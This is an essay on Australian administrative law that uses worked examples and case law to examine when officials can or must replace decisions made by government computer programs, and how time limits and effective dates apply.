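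"Incorrect" probably covers Leah's case if the program skipped the discretion and proper consideration leads to a different figure. It should not cover a difference of opinion. Suppose an official had considered the medicine and told the program to disregard $30, giving Leah $365. A second official who would have disregarded the full $60 might prefer $380, but could hardly call $365 incorrect. The second official could act if the statute instead allowed officials to replace a decision that is "not the correct or preferable" one.

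Agencies can reduce the difficulty by settling some choices in advance. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel suggests that an agency automating such decisions may need written procedures setting out when the usual decision-maker would always be satisfied of something. If the procedures stated that a child's prescriptions always count in full, it would be easier to show that a program that ignored them had decided incorrectly. But a procedure is not law, and a program that followed one without exception could be too rigid.

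### A correct result that seems unfair

Leah's employer closes for a public holiday and pays two weeks' wages early, so she receives $520 in wages in the first week and nothing in the second. The formula gives her $220 and then $380, a total of $600. It would have given her $700 if the same wages had arrived in the usual way, so she loses $100 because of her employer's payroll dates.

The program has made no error, because the law counts income in the week the person receives it. An official who thinks this is unfair still can't be satisfied that $220 is incorrect. The wider trigger doesn't let the official replace the decision either, because a decision-maker can look for the preferable decision only where the law allows more than one, and here it allows only $220. AAP's *Labor backs down on irreversible age care algorithm* reports a real dispute of this kind over Australia's aged care funding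 algorithm, whose results people complained they could not reverse.

Britain's Universal Credit, a benefit assessed month by month, has had a problem much like Leah's. JUSTICE's *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* describes how multiple payments in one month could cause large swings in people's awards, or leave them with no award for that month. In *Johnson*, the Court of Appeal held that the responsible minister's failure to fix one version of the problem was irrational. The minister had argued that changing the assessment periods would require completely rebuilding the computer system. The claimants won by challenging how the minister ran the scheme, which is a much larger undertaking than asking an official to correct one payment.

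Before turning Leah away, though, the official should check where the harsh rule comes from. If the Act counts income when a person earns it, and the words "in the week received" appear only in the agency's software specifications, the program has misapplied the law and the $220 figure is incorrect.

### Should "incorrect" include "not preferable"?

No court appears to have decided what "incorrect" means in a substitution power. The explanatory memorandum for section 101B of the National Health Act offers a little guidance. According to Power and Grove's *National Health Amendment (Pharmaceutical Benefits) Bill 2016* (2017), the memorandum gives the example of a program that is not functioning properly and notes that the official could replace the program's decision without a formal appeal. It also says the power ensures that the official "retains final decision-making power".

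That last phrase is the best support for a wide reading. If officials are to have the final say over decisions that the law treats as theirs, they should arguably be able to change any decision they would not have made themselves. The reference to a formal appeal also supports this reading. A tribunal could give Leah the preferable figure of $380 on appeal, and it seems wasteful to make her appeal if the official already agrees with her.

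The wording of the Acts weighs against a wide reading of "incorrect". "Correct or preferable" had been the familiar standard for merits review since 1979, but Parliament used only the first half. In 2021 it gave biosecurity officers a wider power, using the words "more appropriate in the circumstances", then returned to "incorrect" for doctors' placements in 2023. Different departments sponsor these Acts, so some variations in wording may mean little, but the difference between "incorrect" and "more appropriate" is hard to explain as a matter of style.

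Parliament may also have thought it did not need the wider word. Petrie (2020) notes in *Agriculture Legislation Amendment (Streamlining Administration) Bill 2019* that in 2004 the Administrative Review Council, which advised the government on administrative law, considered automation generally suitable only for decisions that involved no discretion. If programs made only such decisions, each would have one right answer and "incorrect" would cover every mistake. But section 101B is not limited to such decisions. According to Power and Grove, it potentially allows programs to decide any matter that the named officials can decide under that Part of the Act, including pharmacists' applications to supply subsidised medicines.

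A wide reading could also hurt Leah, since an official could reduce her amount from $380 to $350, perhaps long after she had spent the money. The narrower reading seems better on the present wording. It covers errors of fact and law, probably including a failure to consider a discretion, but it doesn't let an official replace a properly made choice just because they would have chosen differently. The Department of Health's *Guide to Aged Care Law* seems broadly consistent with this reading. According to the guide, the System Governor "can always override" automated actions, but only if the action is incorrect. People who think another result would be preferable can still seek merits review of many of these decisions.

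### Checking a result that comes without reasons

A letter telling Leah that her payment is $170 may not explain the figure, and the official who receives her complaint may have little more explanation than she does. The official can still check the figure by applying the law to the facts and comparing the result with $170. For a formula like Leah's, this takes a few minutes and does not require reading the code.

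That helps, because the code may be hard to get. *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (2025) describes intellectual property rights as an obstacle to accessing the code of both purchased software and programs that agencies write themselves, and cites an ongoing Spanish case over an algorithm called BOSCO. Even with access, most officials would struggle to find an error in the code.

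Officials should take the facts from original documents. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated assistance to administrative decision making* (2007) warned that officers tend to believe a system's output, even when it results from a data entry error. If Leah's official takes her income from the screen, the calculation will start from $620 and produce the same wrong payment. Her payslips show $260, for which the formula gives $350.

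Working backwards from the payment can show what went wrong. A payment of $170 means that the program took $210 off the maximum of $380. Since it takes off half of any income above $200, it must have used an income of $620, which is Leah's income of $260 with two digits swapped. If the payment were $250, the reduction would be $130, half of Leah's whole income, which suggests that the code did not apply the threshold. Knowing the cause will help to find other people with the same problem.

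Where there is no simple formula, the official can examine the process in stages. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021) points out that administrative law imposes no general duty to give reasons, and that courts on judicial review instead assess different aspects of how a decision was made. An official can similarly check what information the program received, which version of the rules it used and whether it skipped something the law required, but only if the agency kept those records. According to Petrie, the Administrative Review Council's principles called for a comprehensive audit trail.

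Some facts may be impossible to recover. Mr Chaplin's payslips covered weeks from Monday to Sunday, but his benefit fortnights ended on a Wednesday. He received $473.55 for one week in August 2014, and nobody could tell which fortnight he had earned it in. The High Court held that the decision-maker should count such income in the fortnight Mr Chaplin received it, so his benefit could still be calculated. If a statute provides no way of dealing with the missing fact, an official may have no basis for being satisfied that the program was wrong, and the program's decision will then stand.

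The official has to consider a discretionary case afresh, because arithmetic cannot show whether the program's decision was correct. For Leah, this means deciding how much of her $60 to disregard before comparing the result with the program's. The same applies to decisions by a machine-learning system whose internal rules nobody can state. In both cases, the official should record the evidence and reasoning behind the new decision. The NSW Ombudsman considers that reasons should also explain what part a machine played, so Leah should be told that a program set her original payment and why the official changed it.

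## Whether the official must act or may choose not to

If Leah's benefit came with a power worded like section 3GC, the official holding her payslips could replace the $170 with $350. It is less clear whether the official would have to, because the substitution powers use the word "may". The law can impose any one of three duties on an official without the others: to look for wrong decisions, to consider a request such as Leah's, or to replace a decision once satisfied that it is incorrect.

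One judge drew this kind of distinction in a 1924 income tax case in the High Court of Australia. The statute let the Commissioner of Taxation make such alterations to an assessment "as he thinks necessary" to make it complete and accurate. The judge thought that no taxpayer could force the Commissioner to consider whether an alteration was necessary, but that a Commissioner who had decided it was necessary was "bound to" make it. On that view, the official could leave Leah's letter unread, but could not read it, agree with it and then do nothing. This would also give agencies an incentive to investigate less, so that they would have less to correct.

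### The case for a choice

Under section 33(2A) of the Acts Interpretation Act 1901, which sets rules for interpreting other Commonwealth statutes, where an Act provides that a person "may" do something, the person may do it at their discretion. The rule covers only Acts that received assent after Parliament added the subsection in 1987, and it does not apply if the Act shows a contrary intention. It clearly covers the Aged Care Act 2024. The Health Insurance Act dates from 1973, but the amending Act that inserted section 3GC dates from 2023, so the rule probably applies to that section too.

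The surrounding words can strengthen the argument that "may" gives the official a choice. In the Aged Care Act, the System Governor "may" replace an incorrect action but "must" give notice of a substituted decision and "must" report the number of substitutions each year. The drafters used both words within two sections, so they presumably chose "may" deliberately. Affected people can also seek a correction in other ways, such as reconsideration and tribunal review, so an official's refusal to substitute a decision need not leave them without a remedy.

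An official can have sensible reasons to leave an incorrect decision alone. The error might be only two cents, or a tribunal might be about to decide the whole case. More importantly, most of these powers can be used against a person as well as in their favour. If the same faulty code that underpaid Leah overpaid her neighbour by $20 a week, a duty to replace every incorrect decision would oblige the official to cut the neighbour's payment, perhaps after the neighbour had signed a lease relying on it. Discretion lets the official correct Leah's payment and consider more carefully whether to cut the neighbour's.

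Courts have long read similar words as giving a choice. A South Australian tax law provided that "it shall be lawful" for the Commissioner to alter or reduce an assessment "in any case" and to refund the excess. In *Commonwealth Agricultural Service Engineers Limited v Commissioner of Taxes for South Australia*, decided two years after the income tax case, the High Court of Australia held that this imposed no duty on the Commissioner and gave the taxpayer no enforceable right. However, the Commissioner could use that power whether or not anything was wrong with the assessment, so the case is a weaker guide to a power that depends on finding an error.

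### The case for a duty

The argument on the other side usually begins with *Julius v Lord Bishop of Oxford*, which the House of Lords decided in 1880. Dr Julius, a parishioner, wanted the bishop to start an inquiry into a rector's style of worship. The statute provided that "it shall be lawful" for the bishop to do so, and the bishop refused. Lord Cairns explained that such words only confer a power, but that something in the nature of the act, its object, its conditions or the people it is meant to benefit may "couple the power with a duty". People arguing that "may" means "must" have relied on that passage ever since, although the Lords held that the bishop was free to refuse.

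*Finance Facilities v Federal Commissioner of Taxation*, a 1971 High Court decision, is more useful to Leah because the taxpayer won. The income tax Act provided that the Commissioner "may" allow a company a further rebate on dividends if satisfied of certain facts. The court held that a Commissioner who was satisfied of those facts had to allow the rebate. Justice Windeyer explained that the context can show that a word giving an official a power also sets out when the official must use it.

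Section 3GC has much the same structure. It gives the Chief Executive Medicare a power, states one condition and lists nothing else to consider. Once the Chief Executive is satisfied that the Dubbo doctor's placement ends in July and not April, it is hard to think of a relevant consideration that would favour keeping April. The rule in section 33(2A), which did not exist when *Finance Facilities* was decided, is an obstacle to reading the power as a duty, but a court could find that the structure of section 3GC shows a contrary intention.

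Inaction looks even odder because the program's decision is deemed to be the official's. An official who knows the decision is wrong but leaves it in force is maintaining it in their own name, and other people may rely on it. An official's choice not to act on a view they have reached is also hard to reconcile with the stated purpose of section 101B, which is to leave the official with the final say.

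### A tax office that knew it had charged twice

The best modern test of these arguments was a dispute over land tax on two adjoining properties in Toorak, a suburb of Melbourne. In 2012 the Victorian tax office told their owner that its valuation of one property had included the other, so the owner had been paying tax on the second property twice. The Supreme Court of Victoria's *ACN 005 057 349 Pty Ltd v Commissioner of State Revenue* (2015) records that the Commissioner refunded the overpayments for 2006 to 2011, and that the State Treasurer made payments outside the tax legislation for 2003 to 2005. The company that had owned the land earlier then asked for a further $363,680 for 1990 to 2002, but the Commissioner refused.

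Section 19 of the Land Tax Act 1958 provided that the Commissioner "may from time to time amend an assessment" by making the changes "he thinks necessary to ensure its completeness and accuracy". In the High Court, ACN 005 057 349 Pty Ltd submitted that nobody disputed that permissive words like these could impose a duty. It argued that the duty arose here because the Commissioner had found the error, had disclosed it voluntarily, and knew that the money had never been payable. According to the University of Melbourne's *Commissioner of State Revenue v ACN 005 057 349 Pty Ltd*, Victoria's Court of Appeal noted that a taxpayer using reasonable diligence could not have discovered the mistake.

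The Court of Appeal agreed with the company. It held that once the Commissioner knew an assessment was inaccurate, he had to amend it and refund the excess, and it described his refusal as "conscious maladministration". All five judges of the High Court of Australia disagreed in *Commissioner of State Revenue v ACN 005 057 349 Pty Ltd* (2017). Justices Bell and Gordon held that the power in section 19 was discretionary, so the Commissioner did not have to exercise it whenever certain conditions were met. They cited *Finance Facilities* as a contrast. The company, which had already received its refund with interest, had to repay $1,248,753.38.

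The Commissioner had a power to correct errors, knew about an error and left it in place without breaching any duty. This may not settle the matter against Leah, because the court relied heavily on the rest of the Land Tax Act. Taxpayers had 60 days to object to an assessment and three years to apply for a refund, and if they applied in time the Commissioner "must" refund any overpayment. Section 19 did not authorise any refund from public funds. A duty to amend old assessments would have let taxpayers get around the three-year limit, which Parliament had reintroduced in 1992 because a court had found that a refund provision in another tax Act imposed a duty with no time limit. Justices Kiefel and Keane added that amending the assessments would have been pointless, since the Commissioner had no authority to pay the money back.

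The two judges also rejected the finding of conscious maladministration, partly because the company had learned of the error from the Commissioner. An official who tells people about a mistake and then honestly applies a time limit has behaved better than one who keeps quiet. A strict duty to pay for every error an official discovers could also discourage agencies from disclosing errors or looking for them.

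### How far the land tax case reaches

Most of the substitution powers are not accompanied by a rule like the three-year limit. Section 3GC has no deadline, and correcting a register does not require the Chief Executive to pay a refund from public money. The Aged Care Act gives even less weight to finality, because it lets the System Governor backdate a correction to the date of the original action and expressly preserves other review rights. Section 7C of the Therapeutic Goods Act gives the Secretary only 60 days to replace a decision, so a duty to replace incorrect decisions within that period would not reopen old ones.

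These differences make a duty possible, but they probably don't override the word "may" in every case. The better view seems to be that the official keeps a choice, but has fewer acceptable reasons to refuse as the error becomes clearer and the harm greater. In the case of the doctor in Dubbo, the record has one right answer and nobody gains from the wrong one, so the official may have almost no choice. A court could reach the same result by finding a duty, as in *Finance Facilities*, or by finding that no reasonable official would refuse.

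The wider trigger in the Biosecurity Act should be read differently, as leaving the officer a choice. An officer who thinks heat treatment "more appropriate" than fumigation has made a judgement of degree, and might still leave the first decision in place because the importer has already booked the fumigator or because changing the order would delay the ship. If officers had to substitute a decision whenever something else seemed slightly better, they would spend their time replacing lawful decisions, and importers could never be sure that a decision would stand.

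Whether an official must consider a request is harder to predict than whether the official must replace a decision, because most of the powers do not mention requests. Lord Cairns spoke of a duty to act "when called upon to do so", which suits a power that exists to benefit the person asking. The doctor can argue with some force that section 3GC is such a power. An agency could reply that Parliament created the power so that officials could correct a program's mistakes, and provided no application form or right to an answer. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel now asks agencies to consider the point when they instruct drafters, which suggests that a statute's silence about requests does not settle whether officials must consider them.

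### Clauses that rule out a duty to consider

The Migration Act explicitly allows the Minister not to consider using section 495B, whether the applicant or anyone else requests it, or in "any other circumstances" (subsection (2), Federal Register of Legislation). Even if a person has a certificate of malfunction and a better decision is obviously available, they cannot require anyone to read their request.

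This wording is older than the computer power. *The ‘Fatal Conundrum’ of ‘No-Consideration’ Clauses after Plaintiff M61* describes almost identical clauses that Parliament inserted into migration legislation in 1989, attached to ministerial powers to set aside decisions by internal review officers and a tribunal. Those powers applied to decisions that had already been reviewed, so it made some sense to stop every unsuccessful applicant from demanding another review. The case for the clause in section 495B is weaker, because a person may never have considered the computer's decision, and the certificate requirement already excludes most requests.

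The clause gives some support to the argument that officials must at least consider using the other powers. If Parliament thought it necessary to exclude a duty to consider in section 495B, the duty might otherwise have existed, and neither section 3GC nor the aged care provisions exclude it. This argument shouldn't carry too much weight, because the clause is standard wording in migration law and drafters working on a health statute may never have thought about it.

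Elsewhere in the Migration Act, Parliament has required the Minister to consider a person's case. Under section 501CA, a person whose visa the Minister has cancelled on character grounds can make representations for its return. In a 2024 case, the High Court of Australia summarised the Minister's duty as to "read, identify, understand and evaluate" those representations. The two sections differ because Parliament chose to make them differ, regardless of how serious the mistake is, so a person with a strong complaint about a malfunction can have less right to a hearing than a person with a weak argument about their character.

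### What *Davis* enforced

Section 351 of the Migration Act shows how courts treat a no-duty clause. In AustLII's text, it lets the Minister replace a tribunal's decision with one more favourable to the applicant if the Minister thinks this is in the public interest. Its no-duty clause matches the one in section 495B. Unlike section 495B, section 351 also provides that only the Minister "personally" may use the power.

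Martin Davis, a British citizen, came to Australia in 1997 and lived there for years, mistakenly believing he had permanent residency. After the tribunal upheld the refusal of a partner visa in 2019, he asked the Minister to step in. The other applicant, a Fijian citizen whom the court called DCM20, had lived in Australia since the early 1990s. Neither request reached the Minister. A previous minister had instructed departmental officers in 2016 to refer only cases they assessed as having "unique or exceptional circumstances", and officers closed both requests on that basis.

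In *Davis v Minister for Immigration, Citizenship, Migrant Services and Multicultural Affairs* (2023), the High Court of Australia found that the officers had exceeded their power. Chief Justice Kiefel and Justices Gageler and Gleeson divided the Minister's power into two decisions, neither of which the Minister had to make. The first was whether to consider a case at all. The second, if the Minister chose to consider it, was whether a more favourable decision was in the public interest, though the Minister could also stop without deciding. They wrote that the clause excluding a duty to consider "means exactly what it says".

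The Minister could not let officials make the public interest judgement, because Parliament had reserved it for the Minister. The test of unique or exceptional circumstances was in substance a test of the public interest. The three judges would have allowed a filter that used objective criteria, such as whether a request included a particular kind of information. They also accepted that a minister can ordinarily rely on the department to separate requests that deserve attention from those that don't, unless the statute prevents it.

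Mr Davis and DCM20 each received a declaration that the officers had acted beyond their power, which meant the department had not yet lawfully dealt with their requests. Under section 351, no court could have ordered the Minister to consider their cases, let alone grant a visa. Even a successful request may yield less than the person hoped. In *FEL17 v Minister for Immigration and Multicultural Affairs* (High Court of Australia, 2025), an Assistant Minister had used the similar power in section 417 to grant a three-month visitor visa to a person who had sought a protection visa.

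*Davis* is mostly unfavourable to someone relying on section 495B. That section has the same no-duty clause as section 351, so the court's statement that nobody can compel the Minister presumably applies to it as well. But the winning argument relied on section 351's requirement that the Minister act personally, which section 495B lacks. A delegate under section 495B can consider the merits of a request without taking over a judgement that Parliament reserved for somebody else. A departmental filter that was unlawful under section 351 might therefore be lawful under section 495B.

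### What a court can do after a refusal

If an official refuses or ignores a request, the person who made it can ask a court for mandamus, which compels an official to perform a public duty; certiorari, which sets aside a decision that has legal effect; or a declaration, which states the legal position without ordering anyone to act. If the person can show only a duty to consider the request, the court can order the official to consider it, but the official may then refuse it for a lawful reason. To get an order that the official replace the decision, the person must show that the official is already satisfied of the error and that "may" means "must", or that the law allows only one answer.

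Courts usually send the matter back to the decision-maker. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pillay v Minister for Immigration and Citizenship* (2026), a man challenged a tribunal's decision to leave his visa cancelled. The proposed orders would quash that decision and require the tribunal to determine his application according to law, but would not restore the visa. A court would probably do the same with a flawed refusal to substitute a decision, because the substitution powers depend on the official being satisfied, and a judge cannot normally decide that for the official.

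A refusal under section 3GC should be easier to challenge than the officers' decisions in *Davis*, because the official who refuses is dealing with a power that the statute confers and no clause excludes a duty to consider it. The government might object that a refusal leaves the person's payment or visa status unchanged. Justice Steward accepted a similar argument in his dissent in *Davis*. *When Ministerial Decisions Must Be Made Personally* (Isdale 2023) explains that he thought the officers' decisions had left the applicants' rights untouched, so there was no exercise of power for a court to review. The majority granted declarations even though neither applicant had a legal right to a better decision.

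#### When a refusal is unreasonable

An official who has a choice must still make it reasonably. The leading modern case is *Minister for Immigration and Citizenship v Li* (2013). Ms Li had applied for a skilled visa and needed a favourable assessment of her skills. She told the tribunal that her assessment contained errors and that the assessing body was reviewing it, and asked the tribunal to wait. The tribunal replied that she had had enough opportunities and decided against her. It had a discretion to adjourn, but the High Court held that it had used that discretion unreasonably.

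The court presumed that when Parliament grants a discretion, it intends the holder to use it reasonably. Three of the judges wrote that a court may find a decision unreasonable if it "lacks an evident and intelligible justification". Judges still cannot overturn a refusal just because they would have been more generous. Reasonable officials can disagree, and a court has to accept any answer within the range open to them.

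Leah's official could probably justify waiting if the tribunal were hearing her case on Thursday. The official would struggle to justify saying only that $170 was wrong but would stay in place. Writing that the computer's decision was final would be a more basic error, because the official would have misunderstood the power. A policy of never replacing decisions on request would fetter the discretion. Lack of staff might justify correcting the largest underpayments first, but this explanation weakens as the months pass, particularly when the correction takes ten minutes. In the British case *Johnson*, the minister blamed the computer system but lost.

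The Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977 often entitles someone affected by a federal decision to ask for written reasons. A person in Leah's position should usually do this before suing, because she needs to know the official's justification to argue about it. If the official never replied to her letter, there may be no decision to give reasons for. She would then have to establish that the official had a duty to consider her request, and ask the court to enforce that duty.

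Little of this control applies to section 495B. If a delegate considers a request and refuses it, a court can presumably review whether the refusal was reasonable, subject to the Migration Act's own restrictions on judicial review. But if nobody considers the request, the court has no exercise of discretion to review and no duty to enforce. The three judges in *Davis* left open whether officers who filter requests under general executive power must also act reasonably, calling it "a very large question".

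#### Challenging the original decision

People can sometimes avoid the dispute about "may" by relying on a separate duty in the Act. Under the Health Insurance Act, the Chief Executive "must" enter the period of a doctor's placement. If the program enters the wrong period, the doctor can argue that the Chief Executive has not yet performed this duty, and ask for an order requiring the Chief Executive to do so. Medicare could reply that the law treats the program's entry as the Chief Executive's own, so the Chief Executive has performed the duty, though badly. The doctor could answer that the duty is to enter the correct period, so entering a different one does not fulfil it.

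A person can also seek judicial review of the computer's decision itself. If a court sets the decision aside, the official normally has to decide again under the ordinary provision and no longer needs the substitution power. Judicial review can correct legal errors, but it will seldom help where the program applied the law properly to a wrong figure, which is when a substitution power is most useful.

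### The duty to take reasonable steps

The closest thing in the Aged Care Act to a duty to look for errors is subsection 583(1), which requires the System Governor to take all reasonable steps to ensure that programs take only valid actions. Rules made under the Act can also prescribe particular things the System Governor must do. The duty mainly concerns how a program is designed and run, including steps such as testing it before launch, checking it again when the law changes and investigating a pattern of strange results. It does not require anyone to open each file or replace any particular decision.

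The duty also concerns whether decisions are valid, which is a narrower question than whether they are correct. The older woman whose classification was too low because of a missing answer received an incorrect decision, but not necessarily an invalid one. A program that regularly made such mistakes would be a serious problem, but subsection 583(1) might not require the System Governor to prevent them. In practice, the same tests would often find both invalid and incorrect decisions.

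Under subsection 583(3), a breach of this duty does not invalidate what the program did. For example, if the department launches a program without testing it and the program happens to classify a man correctly, his classification stands. A note in the Federal Register of Legislation's text adds that an action may be invalid even if the System Governor took every reasonable step. Thorough testing would not, for instance, make a decision valid if the Act does not allow it.

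This separation is sensible because, without it, one missed test could cast doubt on every classification the program had made, including thousands of correct ones that people depend on for their care. But proving that the department was careless does not change a person's classification. They still have to show that something was wrong with the decision about them, and then persuade the System Governor, a reviewer or a court to deal with it.

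The duty still has some effect. A court could in principle declare that the System Governor had breached it, although a person seeking that declaration would need a sufficient interest in the matter, and "all reasonable steps" leaves the department much room to choose its methods. Evidence of a breach could also help somebody challenge a refusal to substitute. If the department knew that an update had broken the program, left it running, and then told the woman with the low classification that it would not look at individual cases, it would find it difficult to give an intelligible justification for that refusal.

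## Time limits, effective dates and what can be done without the power

Section 7C of the Therapeutic Goods Act, in the Federal Register of Legislation, gives the Secretary 60 days to replace a computer program's decision, counting the day it was made. If a program lists a medicine on 1 March, the Secretary can replace that decision until the end of 29 April. The period runs even if nobody has noticed a mistake, and the section does not allow it to be extended.

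The powers in the Health Insurance, National Health, Aged Care, Biosecurity and Migration Acts have no time limit. Section 223A of the Patents Act 1990, as enacted and reprinted in Patentology's *Computerised Decision-Making* (2018), has none either. The 2018 amendments that added it also put almost identical provisions into the trade marks, designs and plant breeder's rights Acts. Other Acts may set time limits, since the Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024) counted 46 pieces of primary legislation that authorise automated decisions. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel asks agencies instructing it on new powers to consider a time limit, but doesn't suggest a length.

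### Arguments for and against a deadline

The main argument for a deadline is that people act on official decisions. The TGA has used its program to decide applications to list medicines since September 2016. A company with a new listing might order 40,000 bottles and sign a contract with a pharmacy chain, which would be a serious risk if the Secretary could replace the listing decision three years later. Other people may also rely on a decision. A manufacturer might start making a product because a program had refused to extend a competitor's patent, and the Patents Act sets no deadline for replacing that refusal.

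The company with the medicine still faces some risk after 60 days. Under section 9D of the same Act, the Secretary may vary an entry in the register of therapeutic goods that contains incomplete or incorrect information. The Secretary can do this without a request, and the section sets no deadline.

The main argument against a short deadline is that programming errors often come to light late. If a faulty update went live on 1 March and somebody discovered it on 30 June, section 7C would let the Secretary replace decisions the program had made since 2 May, but not those from March and April, although the same fault affected all of them. Real delays can be much longer. The Commonwealth Ombudsman notes media reports in late 2024 and early 2025 of failures in the job seeker compliance system that dated back to 2018.

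Sixty days can also be too short for a person who complains promptly. Mr D's lawyer sent the immigration department the tribunal decision in his client's favour, but the department told Mr D to apply for a new bridging visa and then refused his first two applications. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, it took over two months to correct the error. A 60-day power to replace the cancellation could have expired while Mr D was still arguing with the department.

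Reliance is a good reason to stop officials from taking a benefit away after a long time, but a weak reason to stop them from correcting a decision when the correction would help the person who received it, unless somebody else has relied on the mistake. Section 7C applies the same 60-day limit to both, so a company whose medicine the program wrongly refused to list also loses this remedy when the limit expires.

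### How far back a new decision can reach

Under subsection 582(5) of the Aged Care Act, the System Governor may specify the day on which a substituted action takes effect. That day may be in the future, but under subsection (5A) it cannot be earlier than the day of the computer's action. If the System Governor specifies no day, the substituted action takes effect on the day of the computer's action.

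Assuming the same rules apply to Leah's benefit, the effective date determines how much she is owed in arrears. On Monday 2 February 2026, the program decides to pay her $170 a week because a clerk typed her income as $620. On Monday 27 April, an official replaces that decision with one for $350 a week. If the official specifies no date, the new decision takes effect on 2 February. Leah has been underpaid by $180 a week for 12 weeks, so she should receive $2,160 in arrears. If the official specifies 30 March, the arrears cover only four weeks and come to $720. The official cannot specify 26 January, even if Leah was already eligible then.

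The earliest date can therefore be a problem when the computer's mistake was to act late. If a program should have classified an older man on 1 February but did so on 1 March, a corrected classification cannot take effect before 1 March. Treating the failure to act in February as the action to replace may avoid this, but the Act has no rule for dating a failure to act.

The same rules can work against a person. Suppose that on 2 February 2026 the program starts paying Leah's neighbour $20 a week too much, and nobody notices for 52 weeks. On 1 February 2027 an official makes a substituted decision for the lower rate. If the official specifies that day as the effective date, the neighbour keeps the past payments and receives $20 a week less in future. If the official forgets to specify a date, the lower rate applies from 2 February 2026 under the same default that helped Leah, and the neighbour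 may owe the $1,040 overpaid.

In aged care, much of the funding for home support goes through accounts that providers claim against, so a backdated increase may not put any cash in an older person's hands. It also cannot provide care the person has already missed, such as help with showering. If a reduction is backdated, section 582 does not specify who, if anyone, must repay the cost of services that a provider has already delivered.

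Most laws on automated decisions don't specify when a substituted decision takes effect, according to the Attorney-General's Department. The word "substitute" may suggest that the new decision replaces the old one from the beginning, but Parliament spelled this out in the Aged Care Act, which suggests that the word alone may not be enough. If Medicare corrects the Dubbo doctor's entry in June, the new entry can show a placement from February to July. That might not help patients the doctor saw in May if their benefits depend on what the register showed that day.

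### Protection from a backdated reduction

The neighbour is best protected if the official chooses a later effective date. That choice has to be reasonable, like other uses of a discretion. If the agency caused the error and the neighbour couldn't have spotted it, an official might struggle to justify backdating the reduction by a full year. Backdating would be easier to justify if the neighbour had lied about their income.

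The neighbour can also usually expect a chance to respond before the official decides, under procedural fairness, the common law duty to hear a person before making a decision that harms their interests. The Aged Care Act adds only a requirement to give written notice within 14 days after the substituted decision. The Attorney-General's Department has suggested that a general law on automated decisions could expressly require procedural fairness before substitution. That would help here, because an official looking at a payment record would not know that the neighbour had signed a lease.

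If the reduction does create a debt, the person may not have to repay it. The department describes existing laws, not specific to automation, that require an agency to waive a debt caused by its own error if the person received the money in good faith and would face severe financial hardship if the agency recovered it. An honest person who can afford to repay $1,040 would not meet that test. Other laws treat a person's actions as compliant if the person relied on an agency's mistake. Such a law could protect a company that sold a medicine relying on a listing that later proved wrong. Sections 582 and 583 contain neither protection, so a person would have to find one elsewhere in the law.

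The Commonwealth also runs a scheme to compensate people for losses caused by defective administration. Mr D's employer had suspended him because of the visa cancellation, and his family had no income for more than two months. The department told the Commonwealth Ombudsman that he had not applied to the scheme and that information about it was on the department's website. The Ombudsman thought the department should have told him directly, and it later agreed to do so. The scheme might help with losses that changing the date of a decision cannot repair, but the agency that made the mistake considers the claim.

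### Treating the first decision as no decision

When the deadline has passed or the Act has no substitution power, an official may be able to ignore the computer's decision and decide again. The leading case, the High Court of Australia's *Minister for Immigration and Multicultural Affairs v Bhardwaj* (2002), concerned a mistake by a tribunal's staff.

In August 1998 an immigration official cancelled the visa of Rajiv Bhardwaj, a student. The tribunal scheduled a hearing for 15 September. The evening before, his agent faxed to say that he was ill and to ask for another date, but nobody gave the fax to the tribunal member, who decided against him on 16 September. When the agent pointed out the fax, the tribunal held a hearing, accepted Mr Bhardwaj's explanation and, on 22 October, revoked the cancellation. The Minister argued that the tribunal had used up its power in September. Lawyers call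 a decision-maker whose power is used up *functus officio*, meaning that their job is done.

The High Court dismissed the Minister's appeal. Justices Gaudron and Gummow held that a decision involving jurisdictional error is "in law, no decision at all". A jurisdictional error is a mistake serious enough to take a decision outside the power that the statute gave. The September decision involved such an error because the tribunal had not given Mr Bhardwaj the hearing that the Act required. The tribunal therefore still had a duty to review his case.

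Chief Justice Gleeson reached the same result more cautiously. He called finality "a powerful consideration" and did not accept that the tribunal could reopen a case at any time just because it had been unfair. He decided the case on whether the statute allowed reconsideration in the circumstances. The tribunal had meant to hear Mr Bhardwaj but failed to because of an administrative slip, so hearing him later was consistent with the Act.

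Officials could rely on *Bhardwaj* to correct some computer errors but not others. If a statute requires an official to consider a person's circumstances before cancelling a payment, and the program skips that step, the cancellation may well involve jurisdictional error. On the view of Justices Gaudron and Gummow, the person would never have legally lost the payment, so the agency would owe everything unpaid since the cancellation. Leah's $170 is a harder case because the program applied the right rule to the wrong income, which is probably an ordinary mistake of fact. The decision in her case would then be wrong but valid, and the official could not rely on *Bhardwaj* to ignore it.

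A computer-decision clause probably does not prevent an official from relying on *Bhardwaj*. The clause only attributes the program's decision to the Secretary, and a Secretary's own decision can be invalid. Someone could argue that Parliament gave the program's output legal force by treating it as the Secretary's decision, but Justices Gaudron and Gummow warned against implying that a statute gives a decision extra force unless the implication is strictly necessary.

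Nobody has yet ruled on whether the error was jurisdictional, so if the official treats the first decision as having no effect and a court later disagrees, the second decision may be the invalid one. Even in *Bhardwaj*, where the mistake was obvious, one of the three judges in the court below dissented. The Federal Court of Australia later applied *Bhardwaj* in a dispute involving a company called Jadwan. Clayton Utz's *What people think Bhardwaj means* explains that the Federal Court did not treat the case as a universal rule that decisions affected by jurisdictional error have no effect, because the consequences of an error depend on the statute.

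The reasoning in *Bhardwaj* can also hurt people. If a program grants a licence that the law did not allow it to grant, an agency might argue that the licence never existed, and the holder could lose the benefit without the agency using a cancellation power. An agency should be much slower to rely on *Bhardwaj* to take away a benefit than to restore one.

### Using the ordinary power again

An official might also make a new decision under the provision that authorised the first one. Section 33(1) of the Acts Interpretation Act, in the version quoted in *Bhardwaj*, provides that a power may be exercised "from time to time as occasion requires" unless the contrary intention appears. In that case, the Minister accepted that the section displaces the old common law rule that using a power exhausts it. This option doesn't require a jurisdictional error, so it could in principle help Leah.

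Section 33(1) works best for continuing tasks. The Chief Executive Medicare, for example, has a duty to enter the correct period for a doctor's placement, and the section applies to duties as well as powers. If the register is wrong, it is fairly natural to argue that the occasion for performing the duty has arisen again. The section is harder to apply to a decision that finally settles somebody's rights, especially if the Act has a detailed system for challenging it. A court may then infer that Parliament did not want the official to keep deciding the same question.

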